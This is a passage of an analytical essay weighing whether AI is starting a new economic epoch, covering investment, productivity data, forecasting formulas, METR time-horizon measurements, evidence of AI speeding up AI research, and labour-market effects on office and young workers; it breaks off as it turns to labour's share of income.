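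For AI, the Federal Reserve staff paper summarised by 金融界 projects that American investment connected with data centres will reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2% of output. That share would be about twice the peak of the telecoms boom and less than a third of the level in Britain's railway mania. Companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, but shortages could delay many of them. The wait for some of the gas turbines that power data centres has grown from two years to more than five.

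About half of the spending on AI goes to imports, so it adds much less to American output than the headline figure. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but its net contribution swung widely from quarter to quarter as computer imports rose and fell.

AI equipment also wears out much faster than railways did. If computers last five years, keeping $1 trillion worth of them in service costs $200 billion a year. For railway lines that last 50 years, the equivalent cost would be $20 billion. Part of the AI spending will therefore have to continue indefinitely just to preserve capacity. If the boom collapses, it will also leave less behind than Britain's railway mania, which lost investors a great deal of money but left the country with the tracks.

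A construction boom raises output while it lasts, whether or not what gets built proves useful. To see whether AI is making the rest of the economy more efficient, we have to look at productivity.

### What has happened to productivity

American productivity (output per hour) grew by 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, according to official figures quoted by Vistage. The timing suggests that AI may have contributed, since ChatGPT appeared at the start of the later period.

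The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI does not explain most of the increase in productivity growth. It finds that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far and that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman's figures support this timing. He calculates that output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

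Output per hour has grown by about 14% since 2019, and Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that, or roughly a thirtieth. But he thinks the most likely future outcome is that annual productivity growth rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%, which would resemble the computer boom of 1996 to 2004.

Workers' reports imply a larger effect. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI raised productivity by up to 1.3%, using survey data in which it saved 1.6% of work hours. Applying the same conversion to the 2.1% saved in August 2026 gives about 1.7%, more than three times Furman's figure. The actual gain could be smaller if people overestimate the time they save, spend it on longer breaks, or finish sooner but then wait for a colleague's review.

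Output per hour can also rise simply because workers have more equipment, which is why economists look at total factor productivity as well. They calculate it by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − contribution of extra labour − contribution of extra capital

In a boom, this figure rises partly because firms run their machines for longer and their staff work harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a series that also subtracts this effect, so it is a better guide to technical progress than the raw figure. In February, the bank's president said that AI's effect on productivity growth was still uncertain (Daly 2026, *The AI Moment?*).

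Later work has found little sign of a surge in total factor productivity. *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) finds that total factor productivity growth has stayed close to its historical average while AI investment has soared, which the paper considers consistent with the dip at the start of a productivity J-curve. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that total factor productivity had not driven the gains in output per hour in 2024 and 2025, and that its growth became negative when the data for 2026 were added. A few quarters of data are weak evidence of either a decline or a surge.

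Alex Imas read the figures more favourably in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), arguing that a large upward revision to the official data was beginning to show gains from AI. Comparing industries could help settle the matter, because AI should raise productivity most where people use it most. Soto and colleagues found that productivity had grown faster in industries highly exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in others. But the gap had been fairly steady over time, so AI probably did not cause it.

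### Why one formula gives two forecasts

Economists who want to predict AI's effect before it appears in the data often add up its savings task by task. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 25% cheaper, the economy saves 0.5% of its costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the version that Daron Acemoglu used in 2024:

gain in total factor productivity = E × P × C × L

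E is the share of the economy in tasks that AI could affect, and P is the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate. C is the average cost saving per task, and L is labour's share of costs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
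| P, profitable share of those tasks | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| C, average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| L, labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Moderate disagreements about several inputs produce the large difference because the formula multiplies the inputs together. E matters most, but if Acemoglu accepted the 60% and changed nothing else, his forecast would rise only to about 2%.

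The surveys of workers offer a partial check. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI will affect 20% × 23%, or 4.6%, of tasks within ten years. In August 2026, workers already spent 5.3% of their hours using AI, and they reported that it saved them 2.1% of all work hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 7.4% of hours, so AI cut the time needed by about 28%. This is close to Acemoglu's 27% and well below the 40% that Aghion and Bunel assumed.

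If all the saved time turned into useful output, the formula would already give a gain of about 1.1%, more than Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. Acemoglu therefore seems to have been roughly right about how much AI helps with a task but too cautious about how soon people would use it. Productivity figures are weak, however, so it is also possible that much of the saved time never becomes output. In that case, the low forecast could prove accurate even though its assumption about adoption was wrong.

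Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 to estimate productivity gains in three scenarios up to 2030. The gains were 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. In the most extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and adds about 2.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

Even that would be a level effect, the only kind the formula can produce. The formula adds up the savings from making some tasks on a fixed list cheaper. It leaves out new kinds of work and any effect of AI on the pace of research. Those are the ways AI might begin a new epoch, so a small result cannot show that it won't.

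### Evidence that fits both views

Most of what we know about AI's spread so far fits a long trend about as well as the early years of a new epoch.

| Finding | If AI continues a trend | If AI is beginning an epoch |
|---|---|---|
| People took it up faster than the internet | Adoption lags have shortened for two centuries | A machine that can help with most mental work attracts users quickly |
| Use at work is shallow | AI remains a helper with parts of jobs | Firms have not yet learned to give it whole jobs |
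| Prices are falling fast | Computing has become cheaper for decades | Machine labour is becoming cheap enough to replace human labour |
| Investment is booming | Railways and telecoms had similar booms | Firms are building the machines that will do the work |
| Productivity gains are small | AI's total effect will be modest | Steam also added little in its first decades |

A finding helps to decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose small productivity gains had a 95% chance of appearing at this stage of a long trend and an 85% chance at the start of an epoch. Seeing them would then raise someone's confidence in the trend only from 50% to about 53%. The same small gains are stronger evidence against the view that AI would transform the economy within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

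The 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI is the most unusual of these findings, because the prices of electricity and computers never fell that fast. How much it matters depends on what AI can do without people. A further fall will change little if every draft still needs an expensive expert, but if AI can do the expert's part as well, the same fall would make expert work, the economy's scarcest input, cheap.

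Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries highly exposed to AI and those that are not. Such a gap would be good evidence that AI had begun to raise productivity, but it would not yet be evidence of a new epoch, because electricity and computers also produced productivity surges that later faded.

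## Whether AI removes the human limits on earlier technologies

Electric motors and computers were slow to raise productivity, partly because people needed years to invent uses for them and rebuild organisations around them. If AI can do this work itself, those delays are a poor guide to how long AI will take to change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect many of the delays to remain.

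The idea that AI will avoid the delays of earlier technologies rests on three separate claims: that it speeds up research across the economy, that it speeds up research on AI, and that it speeds up its own adoption by firms. People often use evidence for one to support another, but the effects on the economy would differ. Faster adoption alone would bring AI's gains sooner without permanently raising the growth rate. Faster AI research alone would produce better models, but hospitals and factories might still take years to change enough to benefit from them. A lasting rise in growth depends mostly on faster research across the economy.

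### Research in general

Research has been getting harder for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research effort produces, halves about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole. It has also fallen in farming, medicine and computer chips. Research effort therefore has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

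This limits what a one-off improvement can do. Suppose AI doubles every researcher's effective effort overnight and then stops improving, while the number of researchers keeps growing as before. Technology advances twice as fast at first, but researchers also use up the easier discoveries twice as fast. After 13 years technology is advancing only a third faster than it would have without AI, and after 26 years about a seventh faster. Technology would keep advancing at double the old rate only if effective research effort doubled every six and a half years.

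AI has already solved problems that defeated the best human researchers. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Such a result is strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know.

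But mathematics is an unusually favourable field, because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can try thousands of approaches and easily discard those that fail. Developers can also use the checker to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

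In most sciences, researchers check ideas by experiment. For example, a laboratory might be able to run 50 experiments a year, one in ten of which leads to a discovery. An AI system that suggested a thousand more ideas would not let the laboratory run more experiments. If the system picked better ideas, so that three in ten experiments succeeded, discoveries would rise from 5 a year to 15. Even perfect choices would yield only 50. Better choices could therefore bring a large one-off gain, but beyond that AI would have to make experiments faster or cheaper.

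AI can sometimes replace human work. AlphaFold, another of Carollo and colleagues' examples, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which saves biologists much slow laboratory work. But it learned from many thousands of shapes that scientists had measured over several decades, and few fields have a comparable store of past results.

Judgement is another weak point. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to deciding what to study than to solving a stated problem.

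### METR's time horizons

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. Its researchers Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes those people rather than the model.

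In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

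A 50% success rate is much more useful when a machine can check the answer. If attempts are independent, five of them have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the machine can pick it out. Without such a check, an expert has to verify each answer, which is Frey's "verification tax".

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI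 reached a given horizon by only about four months.

Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This means that recent doublings in the chart represent more progress than some of the early ones.

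Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in programming, but that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio still held, a 27-hour horizon in programming would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of ordinary office work on a screen. One 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

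Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from models' general test scores with data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap matters less than it seems if both horizons grow equally fast. If both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would stay about a year and a half behind the chart. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart implied, so the gap widened. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persisted, the chart would be a poor guide to when AI could take over a researcher's job.

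### Whether AI research has already sped up

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

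METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic a month later. From August to October, its staff interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

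The public evidence does not fully support this conclusion. On Anthropic's internal capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump instead of a faster trend, but that the recent unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

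Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access makes the finding worth taking seriously, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning that separates AI's contribution from other causes.

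Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, draw on METR's work in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

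Lifland and colleagues use several methods, including extending recent trends in research skill, automation and staff reports of AI's usefulness. Most of the methods give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but several rely on the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The team published quickly, warns that the modelling may contain errors, and has not determined why its earlier model was so inaccurate.

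### How the laboratories' findings fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate faster researchers from faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the difference. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software improvements that get more from each unit of computing:

progress in capability = growth in computing + progress in software

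Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 without extra growth in computing, software has to contribute 3, so it must advance three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

speed of software progress = √(research labour × experimental computing)

Tripling the pace of software progress with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

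By the same arithmetic, AI could be very useful at Google DeepMind without visibly accelerating progress. If it doubles researchers' effective labour, software progress rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Total progress then rises from 2 to 2.41, or about a fifth, which would be hard to see in an index based on a few model releases a year. In July, Kwa (2026) reached a similar view of Anthropic, whose contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa thought this implied that coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output but had raised the overall pace by much less than a factor of two. Others at METR disagreed.

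The table shows how much the answer depends on what is measured.

| Source | What it covers | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind's capability index, to October | no significant change |
| METR | Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI's contribution to progress at Anthropic | 1.7 times |
| METR | Progress at Anthropic from all causes | about 2 times |
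| Cotra | Research labour at Anthropic | about 10 times |

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI doing the research alone. AI could be making a major contribution even if the index is steady, because ideas get harder to find. It may now supply progress that human researchers could no longer have sustained, just as Jones suggests successive inventions kept American growth at 2%.

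The companies may also really be moving at different speeds, or Google DeepMind may have sped up after its October report. An executive's remark in an interview is weak evidence for either. The index and METR's estimate are better evidence, and they support the narrower claim that, at one leading company, AI has probably sped up progress on tasks with clear answers.

Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how far extra labour can replace computing in experiments. In Cotra's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing, so progress has no ceiling. If researchers need a minimum amount of computing to test each idea, progress will level off however many AI researchers there are, for the same reason that scarce tasks hold back output in the growth models. Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that no such bottleneck was visible at Anthropic, but Anthropic removed the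 supporting analysis. Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement could apply only if this limit did not stop the feedback.

Faster AI research is also little evidence so far that other research has sped up. Epoch AI found accelerating progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and a computer can check the answers. It warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

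### AI as its own installer

AI agents that connected models to a firm's systems and redesigned its procedures would speed up adoption even if models stopped improving. In the earlier factory example, replacing the working steam plant would have saved money if the new building and machines had cost less than $15 a batch instead of $20. By making software cheaper to write, AI could make it worthwhile for companies to replace their old computer systems, though it would not do the same for their buildings.

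There is much less evidence that agents already do such work than there is on coding. AI companies are the most likely place to find it, since they have the newest models, expert staff and few legal restrictions on using AI to write code. Even at Google, people steer or contribute to most code changes. Carollo and colleagues found that most other firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Individual programmers have adapted faster than firms. METR tried to measure AI's effect by comparing tasks that developers did with and without it, but 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore considers its February estimate of the speed-up a probable lower bound. Programmers can change their own habits without asking anyone, whereas redesigning a firm means changing how people in different departments work together.

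AI would shorten some parts of that process much more than others. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce a new system, with 12 months for connecting software and redesigning procedures and 12 for testing, contracts and approval. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the project would still take a little over 13 months. That is a large improvement, but further progress in AI could save only about another month unless testing, contracts and approval changed as well.

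Trust takes time for a statistical reason. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a user needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure:

cases needed ≈ 3 / acceptable failure rate

Demonstrating the 99.999% reliability that Kapoor associates with aviation takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. A widely used AI system could handle that many customer enquiries in a day, so it could earn trust faster than any human employee. But if it takes five years to learn whether a treatment worked, handling more patients at once does not shorten the wait. A new version of the model may also behave differently, which would make part of the old record irrelevant.

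The limit that liability places on AI depends less on technical progress. If an AI system signs off a bridge design and the bridge fails, someone has to compensate the victims. Insurers could take on that risk once they had enough data to price it, but courts and legislatures decide whether a person must remain responsible. Physical work is another limit. An agent can plan a better production line in an afternoon, but builders still have to move the machines.

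Start-ups could avoid the delays of reorganising an older firm, but they would still need licences, customers and, in many industries, buildings. The old limits are therefore likely to weaken first in software, marketing and other lightly regulated work that firms can do entirely on computers.

### What would show that the limits no longer bind

The most direct way to test whether AI can handle its own installation would be to give similar firms the same new model and let AI agents in half of them connect the software and redesign the work. Researchers would then record how many hours people spent on the change and how many months passed before output per hour rose. If the delay fell from several years to a few months in hospitals and factories as well as software firms, that would show that past delays no longer apply. If it fell only in software firms, the forty years that factories took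 to electrify would still be a relevant comparison for much of the economy.

For AI research, the most convincing result would be a speed-up across all developers well above METR's 1.4, on tests that include work without automatic checking. The share of code changes that need a person should also drop far below Google's 88%. Companies could measure how much of the speed-up came from AI by giving some research teams their newest internal models and withholding them from others.

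For research in general, the measure to watch is research productivity, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found was halving every 13 years. They counted people's research effort, so AI that did research itself would appear as higher productivity per human researcher. If productivity measured this way rose for a decade in fields that depend on experiments, such as medicine and materials, human effort would no longer set the pace of discovery. A single burst of discoveries would not show this, because a one-off doubling of effort can also produce one.

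## Whether work, daily life and government have been reorganised

The Black Death caused a one-time rise in English output per person and barely changed its growth rate, but it also helped to end serfdom, which a test based only on growth would not detect. Other tests cover changes in how people work, spend their days and deal with the state, some of which economists can measure from records of jobs and pay.

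### Two lives of eighty years

A 2025 essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares two invented people. Thomas Avery, born on a poor Georgia farm in 1865, grows up with mule-drawn ploughs, an open cooking fire and frequent barter. He moves to Chicago, works in a meatpacking plant and a steel mill, and becomes an insurance clerk in his fifties. By his death in 1945 he has electric light, indoor plumbing and the beginnings of a welfare state. Mary Gonzalez, born in New Jersey in 1945, starts as a legal secretary and becomes head of human resources at a law firm. She sees the civil-rights movement, the internet and the first years of AI, but she has cars, air travel, big companies, mass media and wage labour all her life.

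A fifteenth-century peasant would have recognised much of the world Avery was born into, and we would recognise most of the one he left. The R Street Institute calls a change this deep within one lifetime a structural transformation. Its account of how to recognise one draws on four thinkers:

- Fernand Braudel, a French historian, distinguished events and medium-term cycles from the *longue durée*, the slow-changing routines of work, rest, trade and family. These routines can occasionally change fast, for example in a war.
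- Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist, described an "interregnum", when an old order has lost its legitimacy and no new one has settled in its place.
- Michel Foucault, a French philosopher, used the word "episteme" for the often unconscious assumptions that limit what a society can think.
- Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, described a "double movement", in which markets expand and people then demand protection from them.

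The essay identifies three signs of a structural transformation: a society reverses one of its basic assumptions, ordinary people organise their days differently, and the state takes on a new purpose.

### Plague and electrification

Most people in medieval England were expected to stay on the land where they were born and work for its lord. The plague killed 30% to 50% of the population, which made workers scarce. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages and made changing jobs punishable by prison, but wages still rose and workers still moved. More of them began to sell their time instead of owing it to a lord, which gave them some say in how they spent their days.

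Before the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, large businesses needed a fast river, a coalfield or a rail hub. Electricity and trucks let them settle almost anywhere, while their workers came to depend on places with wires, sewers and streetcars. American railways introduced standard time zones in 1883, and factories and schools began to follow schedules set to the minute. The state took on regulation, pensions and labour disputes. Stanford History Department's *The missing politics of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* traces the modern presidency and the eight-hour day to the same period.

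The Black Death fits the signs less well than electrification does. By the R Street Institute's own account, the plague only began a decline of aristocratic rule that took centuries, so the state's purpose did not change within a lifetime. The reversal about place is also much easier to see now than in 1910, when an observer might have pointed to the growth of cities or the decline of the craftsman instead.

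The R Street Institute concluded in an essay that AI had not yet caused a structural transformation. It found some changes in daily routines, such as 23% of American workers doing at least some of their work remotely in early 2024, but the pandemic contributed a lot to that. No basic assumption had been reversed, most people's days were structured as before, and the state did much the same things. The institute suggested that this could change if AI undermined the belief that work depends on human judgement, or that institutions need fixed professional roles.

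AI's recent results in mathematics weaken the first of those beliefs, but few people's daily work depends on whether a person or an AI proves a theorem. "Not yet" is also weak evidence about the future. In 1900, when few American homes had electric light, someone looking for the same signs would probably have said "not yet" about electricity.

Another problem with using government reorganisation as a sign of a new epoch is that it depends on politics as well as technology. The historian Philip Zelikow, quoted in the Hoover Institution's *Hoover Daily Report*, describes a long and "frequently botched process" in which societies do or do not reorganise their businesses, occupations and laws around an invention. If a government failed to respond to AI, this sign would be absent no matter how much the economy had changed.

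### Criteria from the First Industrial Revolution

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, announced in 2016 that a Fourth Industrial Revolution had begun, driven by AI, robotics, biotechnology and other technologies. Ian Moll, an education researcher in Johannesburg (and not the economist Benjamin Moll, who bet against explosive growth), disagreed. Ian Moll (2021), in *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, used the history of the first one to draw up five requirements for any industrial revolution:

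- a technological revolution
- a transformation of the labour process, meaning how people carry out their work
- a fundamental change in relations at the workplace
- new forms of community and social relationships
- social and economic transformation across the world

Ian Moll found that the Second Industrial Revolution and the Third, which brought computers, met all five, but the supposed Fourth did not. In a 2023 follow-up, *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'*, he traced machine learning back to a draughts-playing program of the 1950s and to the Perceptron of 1957, an early artificial neural network. He concluded that AI had evolved gradually within the computer revolution, which is close to Perez's view.

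Descent from older technology is weak evidence against a revolution, because James Watt's steam engine also improved on machines that had pumped water out of mines for decades. Ian Moll finished revising the follow-up in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. Of his requirements, AI agents are most likely to meet the one about the labour process, but they came too late for either article to cover.

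The table applies the tests to the same cases.

| Change | Lasting rise in the growth rate | R Street Institute's three signs | Ian Moll's five requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | no | yes | not considered |
| First Industrial Revolution | yes | no, too gradual | yes |
| Second Industrial Revolution | no, but a large level effect | yes | yes |
| Computers and the internet | no | no | yes |
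| AI | not visible so far | not yet (2025) | no (2021) |

The tests disagree about every change before AI. The R Street Institute leaves out the First Industrial Revolution, the standard example of a new epoch, because an English labourer born in 1760 could have died in 1820 still digging ditches by hand. Its test requires the change to happen within one lifetime, so it measures speed as well as depth. Ian Moll's list, by contrast, is too broad, because it includes computers even though they left most of Mary Gonzalez's world unchanged. Anyone who says that AI passes or fails a test of this kind therefore has to say which test.

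### Farming's decline as a benchmark

Measurements of work, such as the share of workers in the sector that employs the most people, leave less room for judgement. In 1880 more than 40% of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, calculate that this share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade, to about 3% in 1970. Farm output kept rising as machines replaced people, so output figures alone would barely have shown that the country's main occupation was disappearing.

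Deming and colleagues also measure how fast the whole mix of occupations changes, which they call churn:

churn = |change in share of occupation 1| + |change in share of occupation 2| + …

The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count as positive. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of American employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4 points. Deming and colleagues sort jobs into about 20 groups and add up the changes.

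| Period | Examples of what changed | Overall pace of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | farming's share down by nearly 8 points | faster than in any decade of the computer era |
| 1940–1970 | farming down by more than 13 points; transport jobs down from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways | the fastest on record |
| 1990–2017 | secretaries and similar staff in decline (from 5.8% in 1990 to 2.2% by 2024) | the slowest on record |
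| 2010–2022 | retail sales jobs falling; science and technology jobs growing | faster than in any period since the 1970s |

ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017), which used data back to 1850, also found that occupational change in the United States had fallen to a historic low. The mix of jobs changed slowly during the computer age. This supports the R Street Institute's view of Mary Gonzalez's life more than Ian Moll's view of the Third Industrial Revolution, though occupational change does not measure changes within a job. A secretary who moved from a typewriter to a word processor in 1985, for example, stayed in the same occupation.

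Part of the recent acceleration in job churn arises because Deming and colleagues compare periods of different lengths. If the mix of jobs changed steadily, a 12-year period would show 20% more churn than a 10-year one. The years after 2019 also include the pandemic. The data end in early 2024, too soon to say much about generative AI, and the researchers expected any disruption from it to take decades.

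### The missing office jobs

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the American economy had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from workers never being hired rather than from layoffs.

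The size of the shortfall depends on which years count as normal. The figure of 1.5 million comes from extending the 2005 to 2019 trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019, at 1.9% a year, and gets about twice as many. AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* cites figures from The Economist in which the United States added roughly three million white-collar jobs after late 2022. Levanon counts everyone in certain industries, while The Economist's figures seem to count certain occupations in every industry. If so, an accountant at a hospital would appear only in The Economist's total.

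The fall in employment is easier to compare with farming than the shortfall is. White-collar employment is now about 31.9 million out of a total of roughly 160 million, which puts its share at about 19.9%, down from about 20.9% three and a half years earlier. At that rate, the share would fall by about 2.6 points a decade, roughly two-thirds of the pace of farming's decline. I would hesitate to call a fall that fast ordinary drift.

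However, this decline has lasted less than four years, compared with nine decades for farming's, and it began near the peak of a pandemic hiring boom. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak in these industries to November 2022. ChatGPT came out that month, so AI cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The Burning Glass researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom as other possible causes.

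*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million. That is about 7% of workers, well above farming's 4 percentage points a decade. But some of these people would move between similar jobs, which would not show up as change in Deming and colleagues' broad groups.

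### Young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same firms until June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. After November 2022, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

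Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Relative to its starting level, their employment therefore ended about 19% lower in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones (89 versus 110 workers for every 100 at the start). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

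Some details suggest that AI contributed to the employment gap for young workers. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. It also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms. But it shrank when they controlled for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they present these patterns as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused.

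A French study found a similar pattern in hiring but not in total employment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), reports that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms.

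Hiring can fall a long way without changing the number of employees. Suppose a firm of 100 people usually hires 15 a year and loses 15. If only 10 leave and the firm hires 10, it still has 100 employees, but a graduate's chance of joining has fallen by a third. AI could produce this pattern, but so could a job market in which workers are nervous about leaving their jobs.

Generative AI has changed French firms little so far. In *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*, a survey of about 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that most of those using generative AI used it in a limited or experimental way, often for administration and sales. Only 31% of users had noticed a productivity gain.

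Together, the studies suggest that AI may be making it harder to start an office career. That matters a great deal to the people affected and could leave firms short of experienced staff later, but it is a much narrower change than those Thomas Avery lived through.

### If labour's share collapsed at ordinary growth

Labour's share of income is the part of output that goes to workers as pay:

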